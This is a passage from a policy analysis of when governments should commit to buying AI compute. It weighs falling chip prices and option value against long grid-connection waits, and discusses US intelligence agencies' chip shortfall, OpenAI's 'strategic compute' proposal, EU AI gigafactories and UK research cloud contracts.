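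The standard case assumes a fixed purchase cost, so waiting until the asset is worth double its cost would be a poor rule for accelerators. McDonald and Siegel also solved the problem for a cost that changes over time. If the cost falls steadily at rate g, r + g replaces r in the formula for β. The table applies this version to a €30,000 chip, assuming 4 percent interest and yearly benefits that the buyer expects to stay constant. It leaves out wear, so its figures for the case without uncertainty are €3,000 lower than those from the full user-cost rule.

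| Yearly fall in chip price | Required yearly benefit, no uncertainty | With 20% volatility | With 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €1,200 | €2,400 | €4,500 |
| 10% | €4,200 | €5,000 | €7,100 |
| 30% | €10,200 | €10,900 | €12,800 |

With a steady price, 20 percent volatility doubles the required benefit. If the price falls by 30 percent a year, the same volatility raises the required benefit by only 7 percent, because the falling price is already a strong reason to wait. An official with limited time should therefore work on the price forecast before refining the option value. The option value is probably also too high, because the model allows only one purchase, while a government that buys some chips this year can buy more next year.

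Buildings and power connections are closer to the top row. Their prices do not fall as chip prices do, and if demand is lower than expected, the government can't easily recover the money, whereas chips have a resale market. A ministry can decide on the site and the chips separately, for instance by securing the site now and ordering the chips only when the site is nearly ready.

Lapeyre and Quinet used traffic data from 554 stretches of road to test how much uncertainty matters for public projects. Accounting for uncertainty raised the required first-year return from 3.7 to 4.5 percent, enough to delay a typical road by about six years. Uncertainty about construction costs mattered more than uncertainty about benefits. For a chip whose price falls by 30 percent a year, raising the required return by the same proportion would delay the purchase by only about six months. An error of that size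 in the formula would therefore shift the timing of a chip purchase much less than that of a road.

### Buying in stages

A government can also buy part of what it wants and decide on the rest later. Suppose a computing project costs €500 million and is equally likely to turn out to be worth €800 million, because many researchers use it, or €250 million, because few do. On average it is worth €525 million, so committing the whole sum at once has an expected gain of €25 million.

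Now suppose the government can spend €100 million on a first stage, see how much use it gets, and spend the other €400 million only in the good case. In the bad case it stops, and the first stage is worth €50 million. The government gains €300 million in the good case and loses €50 million in the bad case, an average gain of €125 million. That is €100 million more than if it committed the full amount at the start. Stopping in the bad case gives up €200 million of value but saves €400 million of spending. The net saving is €200 million, and a one in two chance of it is worth €100 million on average.

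The gain depends on how well the first stage predicts the outcome. If it is right only three times in four, the average gain falls from €125 million to about €56 million, because the government will sometimes abandon a good project and sometimes complete a bad one. If it is right less than about 64 percent of the time, acting on its result is worse than committing the full €500 million at the start. A stage gate, where further money depends on a fresh decision or a passed test, therefore needs a test that helps predict demand. A construction milestone, which tests only whether the builder finished on time, reveals little about how many people will use the machine.

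Delaying or splitting an order may also make the second stage more expensive. In this example, staging keeps its advantage until the price of the second stage rises from €400 million to €600 million. For chips, the second stage is more likely to get cheaper. A government that buys 500 chips at €30,000 each now and 500 more a year later, after a 30 percent price fall, pays €25.5 million instead of the €30 million it would pay for all 1,000 now. If demand will take a year to build up, staging saves this €4.5 million even without any uncertainty.

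A government that commits in stages, as the EU also does in its gigafactory tender, still has a reason to wait before the first stage. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) found that greater uncertainty discourages spending even more when a firm can halt a project partway through.

### Where the models fit governments badly

Some opportunities expire, as a supplier may withdraw a discount or a company may take the only site with enough power. In the working-paper version of their article, McDonald and Siegel (1982) showed that a yearly chance of losing the opportunity has the same effect as adding that chance to the interest rate. If the chance is 10 percent a year, the value a project needs to justify buying now falls from twice its cost to 1.46 times in the standard case. When the expiry date is known, there is no simple formula, but on the last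 day any project worth more than it costs should go ahead. An expiring budget is a weaker reason to hurry than it seems to the ministry that holds it, because the state keeps the unspent money.

Delivery takes time, but the basic models assume that buyers can use what they buy at once. Suppose a government orders chips at a fixed price of €30,000 each and receives them 18 months later. If prices fall by 30 percent a year, an equivalent new chip will cost about €17,600 by then, so the government's chips will have lost over 40 percent of their value before anyone has used them. The government can avoid this loss by agreeing the quantity early and tying the price to the market price at delivery, but then it has no protection against a price rise like the one in 2026 rents.

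The benefits of public compute are hard to value in money. A company can estimate what an extra chip will earn, but a ministry may be paying for research that nobody will sell. McDonald and Siegel suggest using the analysts' best estimate of the gain to society, reduced to allow for the risk that the gain turns out to be small. Because that estimate may be little more than a guess, it is often easier to start from the threshold and ask whether the benefit could plausibly reach it. For 1,000 of the chips in the user-cost example, this means asking whether a year of research on them is worth €13.2 million. Market rents help only a little, because they reflect what paying customers will spend on an hour of use, and many researchers have no budget.

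Renting removes much of the timing problem, because the cloud provider bears the fall in the chip's value and charges for it in the rent. At an assumed rent of €2.50 an hour, €13,200 buys 5,280 hours, or about 60 percent of a year. Renting is cheaper below that level of use, and the break-even is in fact higher because an owner must also pay for power, buildings and staff. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who rents has a reason to wait until shortly before the deadline and then use many chips at once. This works only if the job can run on that many chips and the provider has them available. A university group that waited until the shortage of spring 2026 might have found nothing to rent.

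A buyer can lose more by waiting when it has rivals. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to keep a competitor out of a market with room for only one. McDonald and Siegel's model represents competition as a fall in the project's value while the buyer waits. With interest at 2 percent and volatility of about 14 percent, a project whose value is expected to hold steady has to be worth twice its cost before the buyer should start. If the value falls by 5 percent a year, 1.2 times the cost is enough, and at 25 percent a year, 1.04 times is enough. A government that claims to be in a race should therefore be able to say how much of the benefit it would lose with each year of delay. The loss may be large if the government is competing for a company that will build only one site in Europe. It is probably much smaller if the government wants to give university groups time on mid-sized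 machines, since another country's purchase doesn't make their research less useful.

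## What a government loses by waiting

A government that waits a year before buying chips saves a year's user cost but loses the work the chips would have done. Supporters of early commitment argue that this loss is larger than it looks. Power and secure sites take years to prepare, and a crisis or an export ban could cut off supply. Supporters also expect that the market will neglect public research, and that early buyers will get better terms and build up local industry. The risk of losing supply and researchers' needs can justify buying chips now. Slow construction mostly justifies securing land, power and a place in the queue for a grid connection, because chips arrive much faster than grid connections.

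### Chips take months, power takes years

In November 2026, new orders for Nvidia's B300 accelerator took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*. The figures come from unnamed suppliers quoted in a Taiwanese newspaper. The wait may get longer, because many chip producers have already sold much of their 2027 supply and the head of the memory maker Micron expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Nvidia itself has signed billion-dollar deals with six suppliers to reserve production capacity through 2028, as Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

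Getting electricity takes much longer. Large data centres in Europe wait an average of 6.1 years for a grid connection, and only one in a hundred gets connected within a year, according to TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years*. Those figures come from AVK, which sells power equipment and may profit when developers give up on the grid. But the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, also estimated in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter about the agency's 2026 report, also reports waits for individual parts. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, says building the data centre itself takes one to three years.

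| What the government needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 (accelerator combined with an ordinary processor) | 14–26 weeks | Faisal |
| B300 accelerator | 26–40 weeks | Faisal |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Data centre construction | 1–3 years | Mercer |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | IEA |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
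| Grid connection for a large European site | 6.1 years | TechRadar |

These waits can overlap. A ministry that applies for a grid connection today and gets it in six years can wait about five years before ordering chips. Buying the site too early also costs much less than buying the chips too early. At 4 percent interest, spending €100 million on land and grid works a year too soon costs €4 million. Spending the same sum on chips a year too soon costs about €27 million if the price of a calculation falls by the measured 23 percent a year, even if the idle chips don't wear.

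European gigafactory consortia have up to 18 months to prepare after signing, but a grid connection takes six years on average. The tender will therefore favour bidders who already have power or can generate it on site. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the American company Crusoe built a 300-megawatt on-site gas plant in Texas while waiting for more grid capacity. That is hard to copy quickly because new turbines take five years.

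The queue for power may be shorter than it looks. American developers have asked for 1,066 gigawatts of connections, but analysts expect utilities to commit to only about 28 percent of that, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. Many developers file the same project with several utilities, and some have no site at all. When the utility group Exelon began to demand financial guarantees, the data centre demand it considered highly likely fell from 18 to 11 gigawatts. Such rules should free up places for serious projects, but they also prevent a government from cheaply holding a place just in case. The IEA estimated that grid limits could delay around 20 percent of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030, which is serious but would leave most projects on time.

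A site can also become outdated while it waits for chips. Saxena reports that operators are struggling to fit new equipment into older buildings because each rack now draws far more power. A government should therefore secure the land and the grid connection early, but wait to design the building's electrical and cooling systems until it knows roughly which chips it will install.

### The spy agencies without the right chips

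American intelligence agencies have already run into this problem. By May 2026, the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The article is a reprinted New York Times report that relies on unnamed officials. The sum is about 12 percent of the $78.1 billion Congress gave the National Intelligence Program for 2026, a figure from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

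Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the 2027 defence spending bill, and that bill may not include the money. Meanwhile, the administration was redirecting $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner.

The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) run their classified models mainly on Amazon cloud networks that have no connection to the public internet. These networks lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT need, so the agencies could not test or use those versions for classified work.

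The agencies lacked secure buildings with enough electricity and liquid cooling for newer chips. Buying more chips a few years earlier would not have solved the problem, because the agencies would have received an older generation. Officials expected a significant delay even if Congress provided the money immediately, since companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres for classified work. The case is therefore strong evidence for preparing secure sites early, but much weaker evidence for stockpiling chips.

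The shortage also narrowed the agencies' choice of supplier. Anthropic's Mythos model can run on older chips, though it runs better on the new ones. The White House let the NSA keep using an advanced Anthropic model as a workaround, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain threat. A buyer whose machines can run only some of the leading models is in a weak position to negotiate with model developers.

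### OpenAI's case for "strategic compute"

On 26 May 2026, four days after the Times published its story, OpenAI asked Congress for a lasting solution. In a letter to the leaders of both houses, the company's chief global affairs officer called for "strategic compute", which he defined as a dedicated, ready supply of the chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical staff needed to run the most advanced AI systems (Lehane, 2026).

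Lehane argues that models improve within months, while new compute takes much longer to install. A government that orders compute only when it needs it may still be preparing for the last generation of models when the next one arrives. This is a good argument for having powered, secure sites ready, but also against holding a large stock of chips, because a new model may need hardware that did not exist when the government bought them.

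Lehane seems to accept this, since he asks for compute that is "refreshable" and for more than a single round of funding. If two thirds of the $9 billion went on chips (a share assumed for illustration) and the agencies replaced them every four years at the same total price, replacements would cost $1.5 billion a year. Lehane does not specify a sum, quantity or type of contract, so Congress cannot weigh his proposal against its cost.

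OpenAI also sells what it asks the government to secure. Its newest models could not run on the agencies' older chips, while a rival's could, so new chips would open a market that was partly closed to OpenAI. It would still have needed a separate deal to serve the NSA. The shortage is still real, since officials described it before OpenAI wrote its letter. But Congress should ask someone other than OpenAI to estimate how much compute the agencies need.

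On 6 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a "strategic national reserve of computing power" in the same post in which he denied wanting loan guarantees for data centres. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that the reserve should benefit the government rather than private companies. He could imagine governments choosing to "offtake a lot of computing power" and deciding how to use it, and he also saw a case for governments to build and own compute (CIOL, 2025).

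Who owns the reserve matters a great deal because an off-take agreement gives a private owner years of steady income. That owner could be OpenAI, which had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and was considering selling capacity directly to other companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*. A long government contract would protect the company if it had built too much capacity.

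Altman wrote that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that too little would do more harm. The shortage of 2026 supports this view so far. But a company that expects to sell its compute at a profit can more easily risk buying too much than a ministry whose users pay nothing.

### Why compute is not like oil

OpenAI has often compared its proposals to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the US government stores against supply disruptions. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) cited the reserve as a model for long-term compute contracts. In October, Lehane (2025) applied the comparison to a stockpile of copper, aluminium, rare earths and semiconductor materials, and his 2026 letter applied it to chips and data centres. The comparison fits the metals best, because they can be stored for a long time without deteriorating.

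Oil stays useful in storage for years, but stored chips lose value as newer ones do the same calculations for less money. Suppose a government buys 10,000 accelerators at €30,000 each and keeps them idle for emergencies. With 4 percent interest and a 23 percent yearly fall in the cost of a calculation, the reserve costs €81 million in interest and lost value in its first year, before buildings and staff. After four years, new chips with the same computing power would cost about €105 million instead of €300 million. The government also can't recover the hours in which the chips stood idle, whereas it can still use a barrel of oil it stored last year. The contrast is weaker in a shortage, when old chips hold their value better.

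The government could instead let researchers use the chips and take them over in an emergency. Wear would raise the yearly cost to €111 million, but if the research were worth €90 million a year, the net cost of keeping the chips available for emergencies would be only €21 million. With a one in ten chance of an emergency each year, that is worth paying if the chips would prevent at least €210 million of harm each time.

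A third possibility is to leave the chips with a cloud company and pay for the right to use them in an emergency. The company could rent them at a discount to customers who accept interruptions, and the government's fee would cover the discount. At a rent of €2.50 an hour, 10,000 chips in constant use earn €219 million a year. A 20 percent discount would therefore require a fee of about €44 million a year, roughly half the cost of keeping chips idle. The government would also pay for the hours it used.

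Such a right could fail in a war or a large cyberattack, when many customers may need the same machines at once, so the contract has to give the government priority and the provider has to be subject to the government's courts. A right to commercial capacity also would not have helped the spy agencies, which need separate, secure data centres. A provider would have to build such a site in advance, and because few other customers could use it, the fee would approach the full cost of ownership.

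There is no well-known example of a government paying a cloud company for the right to claim machines at short notice. The optional second round in the EU's gigafactory tender is a way to buy more later, but it does not provide that right.

American law offers a partial substitute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put orders for scarce goods essential to national defence ahead of all other orders, as Dodge (2024) explains in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*. The government used this power during the baby formula shortage of 2022, and Dodge argues that it could also cover GPUs. The government pays no yearly fee for this power, but other customers have to wait longer when it is used, and Dodge acknowledges that government purchases could displace important private uses.

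The power also doesn't provide money or buildings. The act's fund may hold at most $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriations, which is less than a tenth of what the spy agencies requested. Moving to the front of the queue for chips does little for an agency that has nowhere to run them.

### When another country controls the supply

The same law is a danger to governments outside the United States, because foreign customers will wait longer if Washington puts its own orders first during a shortage. In 2025 members of Congress also proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would require chipmakers to serve domestic customers before selling advanced chips abroad, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). American export rules are still changing, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule to close a loophole concerning AI chips (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves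 to close AI chip loophole*).

A foreign government cannot easily withhold chips that are already in the country. This is the best security argument for buying hardware now, and it is stronger for a country without its own chip industry than for the United States. The argument does not apply to a contract for American chips due in 2029, because an export ban could block the delivery. A guaranteed purchase of computing time from a local data centre gives the same protection as ownership only if the chips have arrived and the contract stops the operator from selling that time to someone else.

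The protection weakens as the chips age. A country that buys in 2027 and is then cut off will have four-year-old machines in 2031, which would still run existing models but might not run new ones. It also needs models that it can use without a foreign company's permission. A government that buys for this protection should work out which services it could not do without, such as cyber defence, and buy enough compute for those. Matching the frontier would require new chips every few years, which an export ban would stop.

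### Research that the market does not pay for

Companies buy compute when they expect to earn back the cost. Much research benefits people who never pay for it, so companies fund less of it than is worthwhile for society. Dodge sees a public cloud as a way to support such research and add competition in a market that a few large firms dominate.

Waiting is expensive here because researchers draw their salaries whether or not they have chips. Suppose ten researchers together cost €1 million a year and could use ten accelerators at €30,000 each. With chip prices falling by 23 percent a year, the user cost of the chips is about €111,000 a year. If the group's output is worth what the researchers cost, buying now is better than waiting when the chips raise that output by more than about 11 percent. Electricity and support staff raise the threshold somewhat.

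The argument for having capacity ready deserves stronger evidence than it has. Lehane's 2026 letter gives the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because the Venado supercomputer was already in place. This shows the value of having a machine when a new model appears, but Lehane, who works for OpenAI, mentions no discovery that resulted.

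Unmet demand is also hard to measure. A public computing centre can compare the hours researchers request with the hours it has available, but requests for free time exaggerate the need. Applicants who expect to get less than they request have a reason to ask for more, and some would drop out if they had to pay anything. Data centre developers similarly dropped out when the utility Exelon asked them for guarantees. A research agency could charge a small share of the cost to applicants' grants and see how much demand remains, as long as it exempts groups that have no grant.

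The case for buying now is clearest where existing machines are about to shut down, as in Britain's "cliff-edge" of 2025. The users are already known and their projects are under way, so waiting interrupts their work. Buying new capacity for users who have yet to apply is riskier, and a small first purchase would show how many of them do.

The case for buying compute early is usually weaker for public services, because the cost of doing the same task tends to fall over time. An office gives up little by starting with a small rented service. It loses more by waiting if its staff need years to redesign their work around AI, but they can begin that redesign with very little compute.

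### Bargaining power and local industry

Supporters of early commitment also expect it to get governments better terms. A developer that still needs a first large customer may accept conditions, such as reserved hours for universities, that it would refuse once the site is full. OpenAI also argued in its June 2025 paper that a compute reserve would send a "strong market signal" to investors and speed up power plant construction.

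The history of American railways shows the risk of setting conditions on public support too late. According to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), the government took on much of the risk of building the railways in the nineteenth century while the companies kept the rewards, and Congress had to deal with the resulting problems later. Brookings recommends requiring fair access for all users. A government can write that requirement into a land lease or a small first contract, so the railway example supports setting conditions early but not spending a large sum early.

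An early public buyer has little bargaining power with chip suppliers. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has indicated production could fall short of demand by roughly $100 billion in 2027. Even the $9 billion for American spy agencies is less than a tenth of that gap. A supplier with so much unmet demand does not need to offer governments a discount, though it may offer them earlier delivery in return for a firm order.

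Early spending also goes only partly to local industry. A European government that buys American accelerators pays for jobs and research mostly in the United States and Asia. The local work is in construction, power equipment and operation, where a rushed public project competes with private ones for the same workers. An analysis commissioned by OpenAI (cited in Lehane, 2025) found that the company's American plans would need about 20 percent of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians over five years. Shortages of skilled labour and equipment now threaten even large technology companies' projects, as Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

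A government that wants local firms to benefit could start with training electricians and expanding transformer production. Both take years, and neither loses value when Nvidia releases a new chip. They would also help private data centres, hospitals and factories that need a grid connection, so the money would not be wasted if demand for public compute were lower than expected.

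## What a government risks by committing early

Land and a grid connection keep most of their value when a government changes its plans, but a promise to pay for compute may not. Much of the debate about that risk concerns Europe's AI gigafactories, which the European Commission announced in February 2025. By March, critics were asking who would use them.

### Finding enough users

Bertin Martens of Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, asked about a model trained in such a facility, "Once it's ready, what do we do with it?" The Japan Times (2025), which quoted him, described a chicken-and-egg problem in which Europe would be building for AI companies that it mostly didn't have yet.

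Hess and Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, tried to work out who the customers could be. They wrote the paper for interface, a technology think tank in Berlin, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They divided the users of AI compute into two groups. A handful of AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral, need enormous amounts to train and run their models. Everyone else, from banks and car suppliers to universities, needs small or moderate amounts. Demand from this larger group is hard to estimate because it varies by industry and changes quickly.

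Hess and Sieker thought it highly improbable that a single European lab could keep a gigafactory busy. By Epoch AI's estimates, which they used, 36 models had taken more than 10²⁵ calculations to train by October 2025, a scale that GPT-4 was the first to reach. American labs had trained 28 of them, Chinese labs six, and Mistral, in Paris, the other two. Hess and Sieker also mapped existing and planned clusters of more than 30,000 GPUs in the United States and Europe. At many of the largest, an AI lab either owned the site or had agreed to take most of its capacity. A gigafactory that copied this arrangement with a European lab would need Mistral, which had already chosen a private partner, Fluidstack, for a large site in France.

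That leaves many smaller customers. If each rented 64 accelerators (an invented figure), a full-scale gigafactory with 75,000 would need almost 1,200 customers at once. These customers can also go to neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Neoclouds are often cheaper, and some, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European. Hess and Sieker therefore suggest that gigafactories compete on service, for instance by helping companies choose software and start their first project. They also suggest reserving computing time for publicly available models, or pooling the demand of one industry, such as German carmaking.

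They propose that governments ask every bidder for an estimate of demand, with evidence such as letters of intent from customers, and for an explanation of what it would offer that neoclouds do not. They also propose that the EU choose a goal that suits its existing AI industry, which probably means giving up on frontier training as the main purpose.

The EU has followed part of this advice by asking for evidence of customers in its tender. But those customers may be American cloud companies, as Open Future points out. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65 percent of European data centre demand by 2028. An American anchor customer would keep the machines busy, but the EU would be helping to finance capacity for the companies it wants to depend on less. Letters of intent are also weak evidence, and a deposit would be more convincing, because a company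 can sign a letter without paying anything.

The Commission answers that interest has been overwhelming. In June 2025 it announced 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier called them a "powerful signal", according to Science|Business. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November 2026 that she had expected only four or five. However, the submissions were not binding and came from companies, investors and governments interested in setting up gigafactories. They show that many organisations would like to build with public money, but they are little evidence of how many would rent the computing capacity.

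In Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, Regnier makes the better argument that European industry wants "sovereign compute", where EU law fully protects its data and no other country can interfere. Some customers, such as hospitals, may well pay extra for that, although European neoclouds can offer much of the same protection. According to Tom's Hardware, Virkkunen says Europe has 30 percent more AI researchers per head than the United States but has held them back with too little compute. Even CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank that criticises the programme, has no doubt that Europe needs more compute.

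Events since October 2025 have also made idle machines seem less likely. Hess and Sieker warned that neoclouds might build too much and start a price war, but in 2026 customers competed for GPUs and rental prices rose. Demand may not still exceed supply when a gigafactory opens in 2028 or 2029, because chip deliveries are also growing fast. Bidders are still worried. According to Fakti.bg, they told reporters that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models, and they object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and inference.

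The public buyers should find it easier to use their share. The firm public money for all seven gigafactories, about €2 billion over five years if states match the EU's part, would buy 160 million GPU-hours a year at an assumed €2.50 an hour. That is enough to keep about 18,000 H100s running around the clock, which is less capacity than the JUPITER supercomputer has. The consortium bears the risk of not selling the remaining capacity, unless a half-empty site runs out of money and its government feels obliged to rescue it.

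The best evidence on demand would be how busy Europe's existing AI Factories are, the smaller public centres that offer computing time and support to researchers and young companies. Virkkunen said in November 2026 that some of the 19 were running while others were still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. Figures on how much of their capacity is used do not seem to be public. Britain counts projects, and Dawn, the public supercomputer at Cambridge, had supported more than 350 by January 2026, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. That count does not measure how much computing time was used, since one project may use ten hours and another a million. The EU should publish the hours requested, granted and used at each AI Factory before it pays for a second round of gigafactory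 time.

### Chips that age before the state has paid for them

Suppose a ministry agrees to pay €20 million a year for a fixed amount of computing over five years, while the cost of a calculation falls by 23 percent a year. In the fifth year, new hardware could do the same work for about €7 million. If rents followed hardware costs, a buyer who renegotiated the price every year would pay about €63 million in total instead of €100 million.

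Bidders can do this calculation too. If enough of them compete, they should offer a flat price that already reflects the expected fall, so the ministry would lose only if prices fell faster than the market expected. It could also gain, as buyers did when they signed one-year contracts in October 2025, shortly before rents rose. The ministry risks more when few companies bid, because the winner can then charge a price based on today's rents and keep the savings as rents fall.

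Kyosovska and Renda (2025) worry about a different kind of ageing in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, an analysis for CEPS. They fear that the EU will build its sites around today's GPUs just as the technology changes. Each generation of GPUs depends on a particular generation of fast memory. The H100 uses HBM3, and the industry is moving to HBM4. An owner can't upgrade the memory later because it sits in the same package as the processor.

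Kyosovska and Renda also think that GPUs may lose ground to other designs. They want the EU to invest in neuromorphic chips, which imitate how nerve cells signal and could use much less energy, and in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learning from data with explicit rules. Part of their case is that generative AI was falling short of its promises and that its progress would level off. So far that looks wrong, since models have learned to complete much longer tasks. No rival design has displaced accelerators for training large models.

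Still, nobody can rule out such a change during a contract that runs until 2033. Hess told Science|Business that the EU should "start small" on capacity and adjust its plans as the technology develops. Research on alternative chips also costs little by comparison. The first stage of a new EU competition for AI that understands the physical world is worth €6 million, less than one percent of what the EU has firmly committed to gigafactories. A government can afford several such experiments while it waits to place a large order.

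### Sites in the wrong places

Kyosovska and Renda also asked whether Europe puts its AI centres where they are most useful. They ranked regions by scientific publications on AI, patents and venture capital for AI start-ups, then compared the ranking with the locations of the 13 AI Factories announced before October 2025. Only three of the 13 (near Paris, in Stuttgart and in Jülich) were in the 20 leading regions. Nine were on sites that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer.

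This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because researchers can use a distant machine over the internet. American companies build many data centres far from the cities where their engineers live. Kyosovska and Renda accept that this distance can make sense if it secures cheap, clean power. Their more serious finding is that only the Swedish AI Factory, and to some extent the Finnish one, had electricity prices comparable with those in American and Chinese centres.

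If electricity costs €0.05 more per kilowatt-hour in one country than in another, a site drawing 150 megawatts costs about €66 million more a year to power. Over five years the difference is about €330 million, which is more than the EU's firm contribution of €200 million to a large gigafactory.

Kyosovska and Renda warn against spreading gigafactories around Europe for political balance. This will be tempting because 18 member states will share at most seven of them. A government can replace badly chosen chips after a few years, but it may be stuck with a bad site for decades. The advice to secure land and power early therefore holds only if the government first compares sites in several regions, preferably in several countries.

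### Dependence on one supplier

When Kyosovska and Renda wrote in November 2025, the gigafactories appeared to rely entirely on Nvidia. Nvidia also controls CUDA, the programming tools that let software run on its GPUs. A university group that writes programs with CUDA has to adapt them before using another company's chips. The more users a public machine attracts, the more programs will need adapting, so the next purchase will probably go to Nvidia too.

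Kyosovska and Renda point out that OpenAI was working with Nvidia's rival AMD to avoid relying too heavily on one supplier, and they find it ironic that the EU was not doing the same. They recommend contracts that rule out exclusive suppliers, and buildings that can house several types of accelerator. They also admit that the EU has very little bargaining power because it has practically no alternative to foreign chips.

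The Commission has letters of intent with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. If bidders use them, the EU will be less exposed to one company's prices, but it will still depend on one country because "the chips remain American" (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*).

A government that waited would still depend on Nvidia unless a good European accelerator appeared in the meantime, because cloud companies that rent out compute usually buy the same chips. Committing early adds the risk of being tied to Nvidia for five more years if a rival becomes much cheaper. A contract can reduce that risk by specifying the work the machine must do, such as training a given model within a given time, and leaving the choice of chip open.

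Britain has chosen to mix suppliers. In January 2026 DSIT announced £36 million to expand the Cambridge machine with AMD chips, partly to diversify its technology. DSIT says the planned £750 million national AI supercomputer will combine a core of established hardware with newer types. But with mixed hardware, the operator's staff must know two sets of software, and users may have to test their programs on both. For a small country with one public machine, mixing suppliers may cost more than it saves.

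### Projects that would have gone ahead anyway

Public support can also be wasted on a successful project. If private investors would have built the same data centre without help, the subsidy only adds to their profits. Economists use the term "additionality" for the share of supported activity that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a government pays €10,000 towards each accelerator in a programme, and companies would have bought 70 percent of them anyway. Each additional accelerator then costs the government about €33,000, more than the assumed chip price of €30,000.

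Private companies are building data centres in Europe. According to Techzine, Mistral announced a $1.2 billion investment in Swedish data centres in February 2026 without waiting for the gigafactories. Hess and Sieker's map includes a Nebius site in Finland with 60,000 H100-equivalents. The French company Sesterce announced several sites with at least 200,000 each, more than twice the minimum for a full-scale gigafactory. Hess and Sieker advise caution about these plans, many of which may come to nothing, but the plans suggest that European data centres can attract private money without a public customer.

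Supporters of the gigafactories can argue that the bidders' hesitation shows a need for public money, since companies that were ready to build anyway would not be leaving consortia or complaining that too little of that money is certain. But a project that no bank will finance may deserve public help, or it may never find enough customers. A consortium can ease that doubt by proving that it has customers, but doing so makes it harder to explain why it needs the government.

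That leaves a fairly narrow group of projects worth supporting. They have likely users who cannot commit early, such as universities with annual budgets, or they provide something that private sites would not, such as reserved hours for public research. According to Kyosovska and Renda, companies will get more than 65 percent of the capacity in gigafactories, compared with 10 percent in the AI Factories. The case for additional public benefit from gigafactories therefore depends mostly on the smaller, public share of their capacity.

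A government that gives a grant to a project that would have been built anyway gets almost nothing for its money. If it buys computing time from the project instead, it at least gets the computing time, and it loses only whatever it paid above the market price.

European industrial projects have a mixed record, and CEPA cites two as warnings. The satellite navigation system Galileo came late and over budget, and the cloud project Gaia-X has hardly reduced American companies' hold on the cloud market. Galileo at least gave Europe a service that the market was not going to provide. Gaia-X entered a market where customers already had good alternatives, as would a gigafactory that rents ordinary GPU time to companies.

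### The objection from pace

In 2026 prominent figures in the AI industry called for frontier development to slow down, and a government that subsidises frontier training would be paying to speed up what it may soon want to restrain. Supporters reply that public compute can serve other purposes, such as defence and public services. Britain has hired Arondite to help its armed forces run AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders* promises 160,000 GPU-hours for projects such as a tool that helps Londoners find libraries and polling stations. Kyosovska and Renda want every gigafactory to have a research programme on AI safety and reliability. They note that EU rules already reserve publicly funded compute for "trustworthy and ethical" AI, but that nobody had turned this into a concrete programme.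 The supporters' reply is reasonable as long as the contract reserves hours for these uses, because the same accelerators can train a frontier model for any customer willing to pay. The worry about speeding up frontier development barely applies to renting a few thousand GPUs for universities, which could not train a frontier model on them.

### How to wait without going without

A government that isn't ready to commit for five years can rent compute in the meantime. Britain planned a cloud contract for its AI Research Resource that would run from 2026 to 2029 and be worth up to £250 million including VAT. The contract would reserve a core of capacity, with the option to add more when needed, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site.

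Without VAT, the contract is worth about £214 million, or £54 million a year over four years. DSIT valued the 160,000 GPU-hours for public-service tools at a little over £500,000, or just over £3 an hour. At that rate, the cloud contract would pay for roughly 2,000 accelerators running around the clock, and fewer once the supplier charges for its own services. That much capacity would make a noticeable difference to researchers, but it is far below the scale of a gigafactory.

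In *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), DSIT wanted a single company to manage the service and buy capacity from several cloud providers. This keeps the government from relying on one cloud provider, because the manager can move work to whichever is cheaper or has chips available. But the government pays the manager's margin and depends on the manager to choose providers honestly, so it should insist on seeing the prices the manager pays.

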